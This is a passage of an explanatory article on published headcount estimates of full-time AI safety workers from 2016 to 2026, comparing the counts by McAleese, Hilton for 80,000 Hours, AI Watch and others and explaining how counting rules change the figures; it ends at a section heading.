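# How many people work full-time on AI safety: headcount estimates from 2016 to 2026

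## What is counted, and the estimates so far

AI safety is work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, but people who try to measure the field's size usually define it more narrowly. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (Stephen McAleese, 2022) defined it as work done to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. This definition excludes an engineer who makes self-driving cars brake sooner and a sociologist who studies bias in hiring software.

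Technical AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend and detecting when they do not. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intended), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). AI governance is research, policy, standards and advocacy work on how companies develop AI and how governments regulate it. Some sources call governance "non-technical AI safety". McAleese also includes writing about the field itself in that category, such as a post estimating the number of researchers.

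A single employer can have staff in both technical research and governance. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese's later count, lists 50 technical staff and 25 governance staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

### Why people want the number

Most of the interest in the headcount comes from the argument that the fewer people work on a problem, the more one extra person adds. McAleese stated a strong form of this premise in 2022, that the value of extra work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is. This follows from a simple model in which total progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of N, the number of people working on it, because people tend to do the easiest and most valuable tasks first. One more person then adds an amount proportional to 1/N, so a newcomer to a field of 400 adds ten times as much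 as a newcomer to a field of 4,000. The model treats people as interchangeable, but a new graduate who needs a supervisor may add little to a field that is short of supervisors.

If the number is meant to guide people's decisions, it doesn't have to be very precise. Hilton (2023) raised an earlier estimate from 300 to 400 people in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Hilton did not think the change mattered much for anyone's decision, since a field of either size is highly neglected. The estimate took about two days, and Hilton doubted that more time would improve it enough to change what people should do.

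Comparisons with other causes need more care. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* compares "a few thousand" people working on the main risks from AI with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 employees of the World Health Organisation. The comparison isn't like for like, because the employee figures include staff such as accountants and press officers, whom many counts of AI safety leave out. The conclusion that AI safety is the smaller field probably still holds, because the Nature Conservancy is one of many organisations working on the environment.

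Some people also want to know how many would be enough. In a comment on the 2025 count, McAleese cited the Human Genome Project and the particle physics laboratory CERN, with about 3,000 researchers each, to suggest that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. The comparison figures are rough because they came from ChatGPT with web search. Another commenter replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

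### Headcount and full-time equivalents

Headcount is the number of people who do the work, however much of their time they spend on it. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is a unit of working time, so two people who each work 20 hours a week count as one FTE.

Writers mix counts of full-time staff with counts of full-time equivalents (FTEs). A half-time researcher is excluded from the first but adds 0.5 to the second. In 2022 McAleese proposed to count only full-time researchers and then, in the next sentence, to count FTEs, because the aim was to measure research capacity. Hilton gives the same estimate as 400 "people" in one place and as 400 FTE in another.

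The distinction between full-time researchers, headcount and full-time equivalents (FTE) matters because AI safety had many part-timers in its early years. In September 2018 a participant in an online discussion reported counting 37 researchers with a safety focus, plus those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. They also counted 38 people who worked on safety part-time. Excluding MIRI, that makes 37 full-time researchers or a headcount of 75. If the part-timers gave half their time on average, which is only a guess, it makes 56 FTE.

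### Four choices behind every count

Anyone counting AI safety workers has to decide which work qualifies, what share of a person's time must go to it, which roles to include, and whether the employer must call itself a safety organisation. Few published figures come with all four criteria.

Whether work counts as AI safety can depend on why people do it. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early survey of budgets and staff, covered self-described AI safety projects and projects that people in the field had identified as focused on AI safety. It left out near-term AI policy and anyone who worked on the verification, auditing or transparency of computer systems for other reasons. So if two people ran the same experiment on the inner workings of a neural network, the survey might include only the one who thought of it as AI safety.

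Hilton instead counted only people whose work bears directly on existential risk. This excludes AI ethics research that might help indirectly, and efforts to prevent a war between great powers or improve how institutions make decisions. It also excludes engineers who build AI systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might later use those systems.

Deciding who counts as safety staff is even harder inside companies. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a self-described rough estimate of safety staffing at the largest AI developers. The estimate was about 373 full-time people at four companies, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column. Mentat objects that nobody has defined a "safety" role here. A company may use the word "safety" for several different jobs, including alignment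 research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and trust and safety (dealing with abuse of a product by its users).

A strict headcount includes only people who work solely on AI safety, while a full-time-equivalent (FTE) count adds up fractions of people's time, which someone has to guess. The 2017 survey estimated these fractions for whole organisations, based on the mix of projects each one ran. In 2025 McAleese looked for teams at the AI companies that worked full-time on technical safety, but acknowledged that many other employees may work on safety occasionally, and that together they could add substantially to the true FTE figure.

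The choice of roles can change the total more than either of these. McAleese uses "researcher" for anyone who works on AI safety, and the 2022 count includes master's and doctoral students as well as people in training programmes. Hilton leaves out people who are still building up their skills. Hilton separately estimates that about 800 people work in complementary roles, meaning operations, management and other support work outside research and policy, but calls this figure highly uncertain. Adding them to the 400 people who work on the problem directly gives a total of about 1,200 in January 2023. The choice of roles also makes it harder to interpret the rise in McAleese's totals, from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. The 2022 count was meant to cover researchers. The 2025 count, which McAleese estimated from team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output, is closer to a count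 of everyone who works at AI safety organisations. Some of the apparent growth may therefore be support staff whom the earlier count left out.

Finally, estimates depend on which employers they include. Listing organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations is far easier than searching every university department and technology company for people who do the same work under another name. 80,000 Hours thinks McAleese's count of 1,100 may miss such people, and prefers "a few thousand". But that figure also has a wider scope, covering people who focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can compete with humans at almost all cognitive tasks), so the choice of employers may not explain the whole difference. A count based on a list of organisations can also be too high, if it includes an organisation's entire staff and some of them work on something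 else.

### One group, five figures

An invented example shows how the rules work. A research group has 10 full-time safety researchers, 4 researchers who spend half their time on safety, 3 full-time operations staff and 3 full-time visiting fellows.

| Figure | Rule | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Full-time researchers only | 10 |
| 12 | Researchers only, in FTE | 10 + (4 × ½) |
| 14 | Researchers only, by headcount | 10 + 4 |
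| 15 | Researchers and operations staff, in FTE | 10 + (4 × ½) + 3 |
| 20 | Everyone, by headcount | 10 + 4 + 3 + 3 |

None of these figures is wrong, but someone who read "10" in one year's survey and "20" in the next would conclude that the group had doubled, when nobody had joined. Two matching figures can also mislead. Someone who includes the fellows and leaves out the operations staff also gets 15 FTE, but three of the people counted are different.

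The table holds two of the four choices fixed, but changing either one can also change the count. If a stricter counter decides that 4 of the 10 full-time researchers really work on ordinary software reliability, the 10 in the top row becomes 6. If the group belongs to a computer science department and is named after its professor, a counter who works from a list of self-described safety organisations will miss it and count zero.

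### The main published estimates

The table below gives the main estimates for 2016 to 2026. Several of the early ones come from a list McAleese compiled in 2022 from sources including the news site Vox, 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd (a co-founder of 80,000 Hours), a presentation and two forum posts. Todd has since given a looser figure in a reply to a reader, and is "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

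Brackets show the estimator's range, where one was given. The ranges from Hilton and 80,000 Hours are 90% confidence intervals, meaning the estimator thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value is inside. McAleese's ranges run from the sum of the low guesses for each organisation to the sum of the high guesses. The rows use different counting rules, so the difference between two rows does not measure growth.

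| Year | Source | Figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* | 7 at MIRI; 3–4 FTE at Google DeepMind; 0.5–1.5 FTE at OpenAI and Google Brain | Technical safety researchers at these organisations only |
| 2017 | Todd, in McAleese's list | About 30 | Researchers at AI safety groups |
| September 2018 | Participant in an online discussion | 37, plus MIRI | Researchers with a safety focus, mostly at PhD level or above; part-timers left out |
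| 2020 | Vox, in McAleese's list | About 50 | People working full-time on technical AI safety |
| 2021 | Presentation, in McAleese's list | Fewer than 100 | People working full-time on technical alignment |
| 2022 | Todd, in McAleese's list | About 100 | Researchers at about ten AI safety groups |
| 2022 | Two forum posts, in McAleese's list | 100–200; about 150 | People working full-time on technical AI safety |
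| 2022 | 80,000 Hours, in McAleese's list | About 300 (100–1,500) | People working to reduce existential risk from AI |
| 2022 | McAleese | 277 (99–558) | Technical researchers, in FTE |
| 2022 | McAleese | 86 (41–203) | Non-technical researchers, in FTE |
| January 2023 | Hilton | About 400 (200–1,000) | Direct work on existential risk from AI, technical and governance, in FTE |
| January 2023 | Hilton | About 800 | Complementary roles, in FTE |
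| September 2025 | McAleese | About 600 | Technical AI safety, in FTE at listed organisations |
| September 2025 | McAleese | About 500 | Non-technical AI safety, in FTE at listed organisations |
| Undated, later than the 2025 count | 80,000 Hours | A few thousand | People focused on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence |
| Undated | Todd | Thousands | People working on misalignment |
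| March 2026 | Olson | About 373 | Full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI |

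## Counts from personal knowledge and community surveys, 2016 to 2022

At the end of 2016, the field was small enough for one well-connected person to estimate its staffing by asking around. Seb Farquhar did this for *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, published in February 2017. MIRI had the largest technical group, with 7 research fellows, and Google DeepMind probably came second, with 3 to 4 FTE. Farquhar estimated 0.5 to 1.5 FTE for OpenAI and Google Brain, another research group at Google, but it isn't clear whether that range is for each or for both together. His estimates therefore add up to between 10.5 and 14 researchers across the four organisations.

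Farquhar estimated the companies' staffing by talking to some of their researchers and to people outside industry. The DeepMind number came from anecdotes about hiring, and DeepMind had not confirmed it. Most of that team had joined at the end of the year, so a summer count would have been much lower. Several key researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from nonprofits and universities, which made the company teams bigger without adding anyone to the field's total.

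Farquhar found more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes in 2016 but gave research staff numbers for only four, so the range of 10.5 to 14 does not cover the whole field. Including only projects that their own members or insiders identified as safety work suited the method, because those were the ones an insider would hear about.

In a later discussion on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, someone asked how many people had focused on AI safety in 2018. The count of 37 safety-focused researchers plus MIRI's, with another 38 part-timers, came from a spreadsheet that one participant had kept and offered to email to others. Most of the people listed had at least a PhD-level background and were working with artificial general intelligence in mind, so the count probably included few engineers without doctorates.

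Another participant, who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, made a quick mental count of 8 to 11 FTE there in 2018. They found the number hard to pin down because new PhD students arrived in August and some summer interns stayed on. The three-person range at this one research centre is 8% of 37.

Someone then suggested that AI safety, unlike AI research in general, was small enough to count by hand. The participant from CHAI doubted that most readers could do it, since many organisations were opaque about their headcounts and who was on which team. They weren't even confident of naming everyone on OpenAI's safety team without someone to catch mistakes. The other person replied that they hadn't meant it would be trivial, and mentioned an easier method of adding up rough numbers from someone at each organisation. McAleese's 2022 organisation table used a similar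 approach.

### Where the round numbers came from

McAleese took the figure of about 50 full-time technical researchers from Vox and dated it to 2020, but it is probably two years older. The most likely source is Kelsey Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018), whose web address contains the date 21 December 2018. The EA Handbook (2020), a set of introductory readings on effective altruism (a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good), linked to the article in November 2020, which may explain the later date.

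The earlier date also fits the spreadsheet. Adding MIRI's 7 research fellows from 2016 to the 37 other researchers gives 44, and MIRI may have grown by 2018. This doesn't show that Vox used the spreadsheet, and the figure may have been a guess. The date matters for plotting the field's growth, because a count of 50 people in 2020 would suggest that the field had hardly grown in two years.

The figure of "fewer than 100" for 2021 rests on better evidence, but it counts only researchers at seven organisations, and McAleese's list gives it as the total number of people in the field. The presentation cited in the list is very probably the *State of AI Report* (2021), an annual slide deck by two technology investors, Hogarth and Benaich. Their team's own research found fewer than 100 researchers working on long-term alignment at seven leading companies and academic labs. That does not set an upper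 limit for the field, and the report also names several newer groups, such as the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, which had ten people. Its summary also gives a narrower figure of fewer than 50 full-time safety researchers at the major AI labs.

A year later, State of AI Report's *2022 report launch* (2022) put the number of safety researchers at large AI labs at 300, up from under 100 in the previous edition. The 2021 figure left out research on nearer-term safety problems, so if the 300 includes people doing that work, part of the rise comes from a broader definition rather than growth in the field.

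Todd arrived at about 100 researchers in 2022 by multiplying about ten groups by about ten researchers each. That October, in a comment on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Todd explained that the Twitter thread with this estimate was off the cuff and missed the last year of growth. By then Todd preferred a figure of 300 technical researchers, but thought it more likely to be too high than too low. The figure of about 30 for 2017 came from the same thread, so a growth rate calculated from the thread's two figures is based on two rough guesses.

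The two forum posts from 2022 are no firmer. In the first, tlevin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, gave a figure of 100 to 200 people doing full-time technical research. A footnote lists what went into it:

- "fewer than 100" researchers as of 2017
- "around 50" as of 2018
- 430 people working on AI according to a survey of the effective altruism community, including people in governance
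- a claim that a technical AI safety course in Cambridge had close to 100 facilitators, most of whom did not work in technical safety

tlevin called the result an order-of-magnitude estimate, which seems fair. Another footnote uses attendance at an effective altruism conference in Boston to guess how many people might be interested in this research. Of about 970 attendees, 89 listed technical AI safety research as an area of expertise. But the first five of them in alphabetical order turned out to be four undergraduates and a PhD student. Scaling up to a community of 10,000 gives about 900 people (tlevin wrote about 700), but that is a measure of interest and says little about how many do the work.

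The second post, an essay against despairing about alignment, gives the number of full-time technical researchers as about 150 and later refers to "around one hundred" people in the field, with no list or calculation for either figure. Another forum user that year gave 100 to 200 as "the latest estimates I've heard", said they had no great reference for it, and noted that this was consistent with Hogarth and Benaich's slide.

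Hogarth and Benaich's is the only round number that is clearly based on a count. The others are close to one another, but that is weak evidence that any of them was right, because people were repeating and combining the same few figures.

### The survey figure

McAleese's list also includes a much larger figure, about 450 people working on AI safety out of about 2,000 "highly engaged" members of the effective altruism community in 2021. The closest figure in an original source is 430 out of 2,357, from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). Its data are from 2019 because the 2020 community survey didn't ask the relevant question.

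80,000 Hours calculated the figure of 430 rather than counting individual people. It started from an estimate that the community had about 2,300 people similar to those who rated their own engagement at 5 out of 5 in the survey. That estimate came from a companion post, *Is effective altruism growing?*, which describes its comparison of money and people as "rough guesses". The 2019 survey also asked respondents which problem areas they were working on, and AI made up 18% of the answers from people who rated themselves at 5. Applying that share to the whole group gives about 430.

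The 18% is a share of answers, because respondents could name several areas and 80,000 Hours scaled the results to add up to 100%. If 100 people gave 150 answers, and 27 of those were AI, then AI would get 18% of the answers even though 27% of the people said they worked on it. So the number who worked on AI at least some of the time could have been well above 430. The scaling only roughly accounts for people who split their time, because it gives a main job and a side project the same weight.

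The size of the group is also unclear. In a correction added in October 2021, 80,000 Hours said the 2,300 were people who had answered 4 or 5 for engagement, not 5 alone as the article had stated. The body of the article still gives 2,300 for those who answered 5 and 6,500 for the two groups together. If the correction is right, the figure of 430 roughly stands, because people who answered 4 worked on much the same mix of problems, but it describes a less committed group. If 6,500 is right, applying the same 18% to both groups would put nearly 1,200 people in AI.

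Either way, the figure is far higher than the "fewer than 100" for 2021, but the two don't contradict each other. Hogarth and Benaich counted researchers in one specialism at seven organisations. Survey respondents reported what problem they worked on, so people in governance, operations or recruitment could also truthfully answer "AI", as could someone who worked on it for a few hours a week.

The survey figure of 430 is also too low in one respect, because it leaves out full-time alignment researchers, such as those at universities, who had never taken an interest in effective altruism or were only mildly involved in it. It is therefore a poor estimate of the number of AI safety researchers, though it does suggest that a few hundred committed members of one community saw AI as part of their work.

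### How far insiders disagreed

People inside the community also disagreed about the size of organisations they knew well. One commenter called the post's figure of 100 to 200 "a serious undercount", because their own "extremely incomplete" count from two years earlier had reached 300. The post's author replied that an early draft had said "under 1,000" and that many people had called this far too high, then compared the commenter's count with the staff lists of some of the organisations in it.

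| Organisation | Commenter's count | What the post's author found |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 34 | 4 in the AI safety research group; 59 staff in all |
| MIRI | 40 | 9 on the research staff page |
| CHAI | 41 | 24 staff in all, including visiting fellows and assistants |

The commenter could explain most of the differences. The Oxford figure included a research scholars programme that the commenter had expected to grow, but it hadn't. The CHAI figure included PhD students. Well-connected people had said that MIRI had many more staff than its team page showed, which may well have been true. Another commenter thought the real number was between 9 and 40.

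The count of 300 also included people in strategy and policy, who made up half the field by the commenter's estimate. Halving it gives 150 technical researchers, which is in the middle of the range the commenter had called an undercount. Asked about the current size of the field, the commenter guessed 600 people "working seriously on at least one alignment project", or perhaps 350 full-time equivalents, but didn't want the second figure treated as authoritative.

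People who knew the field well gave different counts for the Future of Humanity Institute. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 overview of the field, put about 3 people in the institute's group on causal models and about 20 in total, with a question mark after the 20. McAleese's table that year gave 10. Most of the difference probably comes from different views about which of the institute's philosophers, scholars and visitors were doing AI safety research.

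Insiders could at least argue about these organisations because they knew roughly who worked there, but they had much less to go on with strangers. The commenter had also searched Google Scholar for profiles listing "AI safety" as an interest, and treated the names only as leads, not as "confirmed true-blue people". That was a sensible precaution, since anyone can add the label. But if someone in the community has to know a person to confirm them, a serious researcher with no connection to it is likely to be left out. Personal knowledge can therefore give a fair idea of the size of a small, connected community, but almost no idea of how many people were doing similar work elsewhere.

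## The 80,000 Hours estimate from a directory of people

AI Watch, a public website, is the main directory of people and organisations in AI safety. Others can check its list for mistakes, whereas someone counting from memory can include only people they have heard of. Issa Rice began work on the site on 23 October 2017, with funding from Vipul Naik. Hilton used it in the January 2023 estimate for 80,000 Hours to count people working directly on existential risk from AI and to guess how many support staff they had.

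### What AI Watch records

Each row of the database describes a position, so one person can have several rows. A copy of the files on uithub, a site that shows code repositories as plain text, has columns for the person's name, organisation and job title, start and end dates, and links to the evidence. Other columns give the job's relation to AI safety, the cause it serves and whether it is full-time. Contributors have often left the full-time column blank, so adding up rows doesn't give the number of full-time equivalents. The files also include jobs at animal charities and other unrelated organisations, because Rice extended the project beyond AI safety in June 2018.

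Rice had no firm rules about who belonged in AI Watch. The usual test was whether someone had published original work on AI safety, such as an academic paper, a blog post, or a substantial comment on someone else's post. Rice also added people in general roles such as office management, but wasn't sure this was ideal. Some organisations worked on several global risks or were trying to build artificial general intelligence. Rice tried to add only their safety people, but added everyone when it wasn't clear who worked on safety.

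Contributors to AI Watch enter the data by hand from LinkedIn, blog posts and archived copies of organisations' team pages. Ecosyste.ms' *AI Watch and Org Watch*, a page of statistics about the project's code, shows that the project was last updated on 30 January 2026 and has 138 open issues (unresolved tasks or bugs). In the copy on uithub, some rows were last reviewed in August 2025, but the rows for the Center for AI Policy have not been reviewed since September 2023.

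A count based on this database can be too low because the database omits some people. Rice thought it covered the main organisations and that the missing people were mostly individual researchers, former staff and interns, whom most organisations leave off their team pages. That description seems to date from the site's early days, so contributors may have filled some of the gaps since.

The count can also be too high, because some people appear twice and others are still listed after leaving. Rice had trouble finding start and end dates, and a person with no end date looks like a current employee. The instructions for AI Watch contributors include several searches for such errors. One finds people with the same surname at the same organisation, in case "Alex" and "Alexander" are one person. Another finds anyone with two positions at one organisation and no end date for either, since one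 of them has probably ended.

These searches only look within a single organisation, so they don't flag a researcher who has both a university post and a job at a nonprofit. They also don't flag someone who left the field two years ago if that person only ever had one job there and nobody entered the date they left. Some errors that the searches can find also remain. For example, the copy on uithub has two open rows for the chief executive of Encultured AI, one part-time from December 2021 and one full-time from March 2022.

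### Hilton's three inputs

Hilton, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), had first put the number of people working directly on the problem at about 300. A reader wondered how there could be so few after ten years. In a reply under *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton explained that the figure covered only existential safety, so the people in it were probably all part of the effective altruism movement. Hilton guessed that the movement had up to 10,000 engaged members, of whom 1,000 to 2,000 focused on existential risk or the long-term future, and thought that having 10% of these working full-time on AI was a high proportion. (300 people would actually be 15% to 30% of them.)

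For the new estimate, Hilton kept the focus on existential risk and left out people still training for the work. The count included engineers and other staff if they seemed to work directly on technical safety or governance, though Hilton admitted that the boundary was uncertain. Hilton then applied these rules to three sources.

Hilton used AI Watch to estimate the FTE at each organisation from the total number of staff listed, the number listed for 2022 and the number of researchers. Because Hilton used judgement rather than just counting rows, he could allow for some of the duplicates and departures.

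The second source was an estimate by Gavin Leech, founder of the research firm Arb Research. It includes a share of academic computer science as well as a list of organisations. Hilton adjusted that share to fit the narrower rules and added some relevant academic work from outside computer science. The third source was McAleese's 2022 table of organisations. Hilton made small changes to its categories, which is probably why the total is 348 here and 363 in McAleese's version.

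| Input | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Governance FTE (90% interval) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |

### Combining the inputs

Hilton combined the three estimates with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

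- Technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) = ∛30,352,560 ≈ 312
- Governance: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) = ∛1,223,100 ≈ 107

These add up to 419, which Hilton published as "around 400". The technical share is 312 out of 419, or 74%, which matches the published "about three quarters".

Hilton didn't explain the choice of a geometric mean, but assumed that the estimates were roughly lognormal. This means that the logarithm of the true number follows a bell curve, so the true number is as likely to be double the middle estimate as half of it. This assumption suits such guesses, which tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed number of people. It is then natural to average the logarithms and convert the result back to a number of people, which gives the geometric mean. For guesses of 100 and 400, the arithmetic mean is 250, but the geometric mean is 200, which is twice the lower guess and half the higher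 one.

A geometric mean also gives less weight to one very high number, in this case Leech's 580, which is more than twice either of the other technical estimates. An arithmetic mean of the same inputs would give 348 technical and 111 governance workers, or about 460 in total. Using the geometric mean therefore lowered the total by about 40 people, which is very small compared with the interval of 200 to 1,000.

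The choice of inputs matters more. Dropping Leech's estimate and taking the geometric mean of the other two gives about 340 people. Dropping AI Watch gives about 480, and dropping McAleese's table gives about 460. Hilton also weighted all three equally, although Leech's technical range is by far the widest, with an upper end almost 15 times its lower end. Giving more weight to the inputs with narrower ranges would lower the total to about 380, but a narrow range may just mean that the estimator was overconfident.

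### Whether the inputs are independent

The three estimates cover many of the same organisations, and Hilton adjusted all of them to fit one set of rules, so averaging them cancels out less error than if they were independent. If those rules are too strict about what counts as direct work, all three estimates will be too low, and averaging them won't correct this.

The totals from AI Watch and McAleese's table are nearly identical, at 347 and 348, but their breakdowns differ. The AI Watch input has 71 fewer technical workers and 70 more governance workers, which makes its governance count almost twice McAleese's. The matching totals are therefore weaker confirmation of each other than they seem. The two sources may have put about 70 of the same people in different categories, which is plausible for organisations that did both kinds of work, or the match could be a coincidence.

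Overlap should also make the final interval wider. The two intervals below assume that the combined estimates are 312 and 107 and that each input is lognormal with the range Hilton gave it, and they add the technical and governance limits together. If the errors in the three inputs were unrelated, the 90% interval for the total would run from about 230 to 760. If all three always erred in the same direction by a similar degree, it would run from about 150 to 1,150. Hilton's published interval of 200 to 1,000 is roughly halfway between these two, which seems about right for sources that overlap this much.

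Hilton also meant the uncertainty to cover the definition, so that it would be truthful to give this number across a range of plausible meanings of "working directly on reducing existential risk from AI". That range of meanings could still be too narrow. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the 80,000 Hours post objected that the count leaves out many researchers whose work is "technically indistinguishable" from the work it includes. The commenter added that there is little consensus about which research reduces existential risk most, and that even the people counted don't know.

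This objection is good if 400 is meant to count people producing useful safety research, but weaker if it is meant to count people who do the research because they are worried about existential risk, which is closer to what Hilton's rules pick out. Of the three inputs, only Leech's, with an upper limit of 1,848 technical workers, could include many of the researchers the commenter had in mind.

### The 800 people in complementary roles

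The estimate for support staff rests on much weaker evidence. Hilton calculated the ratio between the number of researchers and the number of staff in 2022 at each relevant organisation for which AI Watch had enough data, then used the average ratio to estimate the number of support staff in the whole field. The mean estimate was 770 FTE, published as "around 800", with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357.

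Hilton's post doesn't give the average ratio. If the calculation started from the 419 direct workers, a result of 770 implies that about 35% of staff were researchers. The answer is very sensitive to this percentage, as an example with 400 direct workers shows:

| Share of staff who do direct work | Support staff for 400 direct workers |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Almost none |
| One half | 400 |
| One third | 800 |
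| One sixth | 2,000 |

Small research groups with no office manager and large institutes with many administrators could fall at opposite ends of this table. Hilton set the confidence interval using the standard deviation of the ratios, which measures how much the organisations differed from one another. If Hilton used it unchanged, the interval is wider than it needed to be, because an average across many organisations is more certain than the figure for any one of them. With 25 organisations, the uncertainty in the average would be a fifth of the standard deviation.

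Hilton also assumed that the ratio followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). A wide bell curve includes impossible values, such as an organisation with more researchers than staff. The lower limit of 2 probably comes from ratios close to 1, where almost everyone is a researcher. That is implausible for the whole field, because organisations also need people to handle work such as payroll and visa applications.

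The figure of 800 is probably too high, though the interval easily includes lower values. Where Rice couldn't tell who worked on safety, AI Watch lists the whole organisation, so some of the apparent support staff may have worked on pandemics or on building AI products. McAleese's later count also suggests that 800 is too high. It was closer to a count of everyone at AI safety organisations and found about 1,100 FTE in 2025, yet Hilton's two figures already add up to about 1,200 for January 2023. The two lists of organisations differ, but it's hard to believe that the field shrank over those years.

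### From 300 to 400 to "a few thousand"

The 80,000 Hours profile gave a figure of 300 until 19 December 2022. Hilton said the change to 400 was hopefully a better estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers. The earlier estimate took three or four hours to produce and put two thirds of the people in technical research, which makes about 200 technical and 100 governance workers. The new estimate has 312 technical workers and 107 in governance, so nearly all of the increase is in technical research. Much of that increase may come from Leech's figures for academia, since AI Watch and McAleese's table alone would give about 230 technical workers.

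Hilton stopped after about two days, partly because more work seemed unlikely to remove the large errors in the data or the need for subjective judgements about who counted. Hilton hoped that the remaining mistakes would roughly cancel out, as they often do in a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation built from several guesses). Random mistakes about individual organisations can cancel out this way, but a definition that is too strict or too loose throughout would make the total too low or too high.

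Two days was probably enough for an estimate meant for career advice. But people later used the figure for other purposes, including measuring growth, where the difference between 300 and 400 matters a lot. If the field had 1,100 people in 2025, it had grown by a factor of 3.7 from 300 or 2.8 from 400.

The estimate of 400 was still in use in 2024, when an Effective Altruism Forum user called Vaipan asked if anyone had redone the calculation now that there were many new organisations. Vaipan assumed the true number was higher by then. McAleese had no newer count, so took the 2022 total of about 400 and applied growth of 28% a year for a year and a half, which gives about 580. That growth rate came from a model of technical researchers only. McAleese also suspected that academic work had grown faster than the new organisations, in which case the real number could be much higher. A later answer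 in the same thread gave the 2025 count of 1,100.

McAleese's table is one of Hilton's three inputs, so their matching estimates of 400 are not independent. The estimates also match only after rounding, since the unrounded totals are 363 and 419.

80,000 Hours has since replaced Hilton's profile with *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which reuses some of the old text. The new profile again gives the 2022 figure as 300, without mentioning the correction to 400, and describes these people as reducing "catastrophic" rather than "existential" risks. It then cites the 2025 count of 1,100 as a possible undercount and estimates that "a few thousand" people now work on major AI risks.

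That estimate of a few thousand has a wider scope than Hilton's. 80,000 Hours notes that not all of these people focus on power-seeking AI, meaning AI systems that try to gain control at humans' expense. It separately treats other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power. 80,000 Hours repeated the figure in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published on 24 February 2026. Neither article includes a calculation or a range.

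The apparent tenfold growth from 300 to "a few thousand" combines several different changes. The step from 300 to 400 corrected the 2022 estimate. The step from 400 to 1,100 was partly real growth and partly a broader count of staff. The step from 1,100 to a few thousand was a change of scope. 80,000 Hours is clearly right that the field has grown, but its figures can't show by how much.

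## Adding up staff organisation by organisation, 2022 and 2025

In September 2022 and again three years later, McAleese listed organisations, estimated how many people at each one worked on AI safety, and added up the estimates. The total rose from about 400 to about 1,100, but the two lists differ so much that most of the rise comes from organisations that are only on the second one.

### The 2022 table

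For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese used four kinds of evidence, here in order from most to least reliable:

1. web pages on which an organisation lists its researchers
2. answers from people who worked there
3. publications and forum posts, which McAleese scraped (collected automatically) to count the authors
4. LinkedIn's data on the number of employees

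The third method, counting authors, varied by source. McAleese counted everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on alignment. DeepMind tags its safety publications, so McAleese could count their authors directly, but had to sort OpenAI's publications by hand first. This method can overcount by including an engineer who helped with a single safety paper, and undercount by missing safety staff who haven't published anything.

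McAleese gave each organisation a headcount estimate, a lower and an upper bound (labelled as a 95% confidence interval), and a rating for how much information he had.

| Technical research, 2022 | Estimate | Bounds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 80 | 15–150 | Medium |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 25 | 5–50 | Medium |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | Medium |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | Medium |
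| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | Low |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 | High |
| MIRI | 10 | 5–20 | High |
| Conjecture | 10 | 5–20 | High |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 5–30 | Medium |
| Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) | 10 | 5–15 | High |
| Center for AI Safety | 10 | 5–14 | High |
| GoodAI | 10 | 5–15 | High |
| Sam Bowman's group | 8 | 2–10 | Medium |
| Jacob Steinhardt's group | 8 | 2–10 | Medium |
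| David Krueger's group | 7 | 5–10 | High |
| Algorithmic Alignment Group, MIT | 5 | 3–7 | High |
| Apart Research | 4 | 3–6 | High |
| Aligned AI | 4 | 2–5 | High |
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, Carnegie Mellon | 3 | 2–8 | Medium |
| Alignment of Complex Systems group, Prague | 2 | 2–8 | Medium |
| Alignment Research Center | 2 | 2–5 | High |
| Encultured AI | 2 | 1–5 | High |
| **Total** | **277** | **99–558** | Medium |

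A second table of 13 rows put the number of non-technical researchers at 86, with bounds of 41 and 203. McAleese trusted this table less, because non-technical research is harder to define and less effort had gone into counting it. The two tables add up to 363. The well-known figure of 400 comes from rounding 277 up to 300 and 86 up to 100, which adds 37 people McAleese hadn't counted.

### Why 99 to 558 is probably too wide

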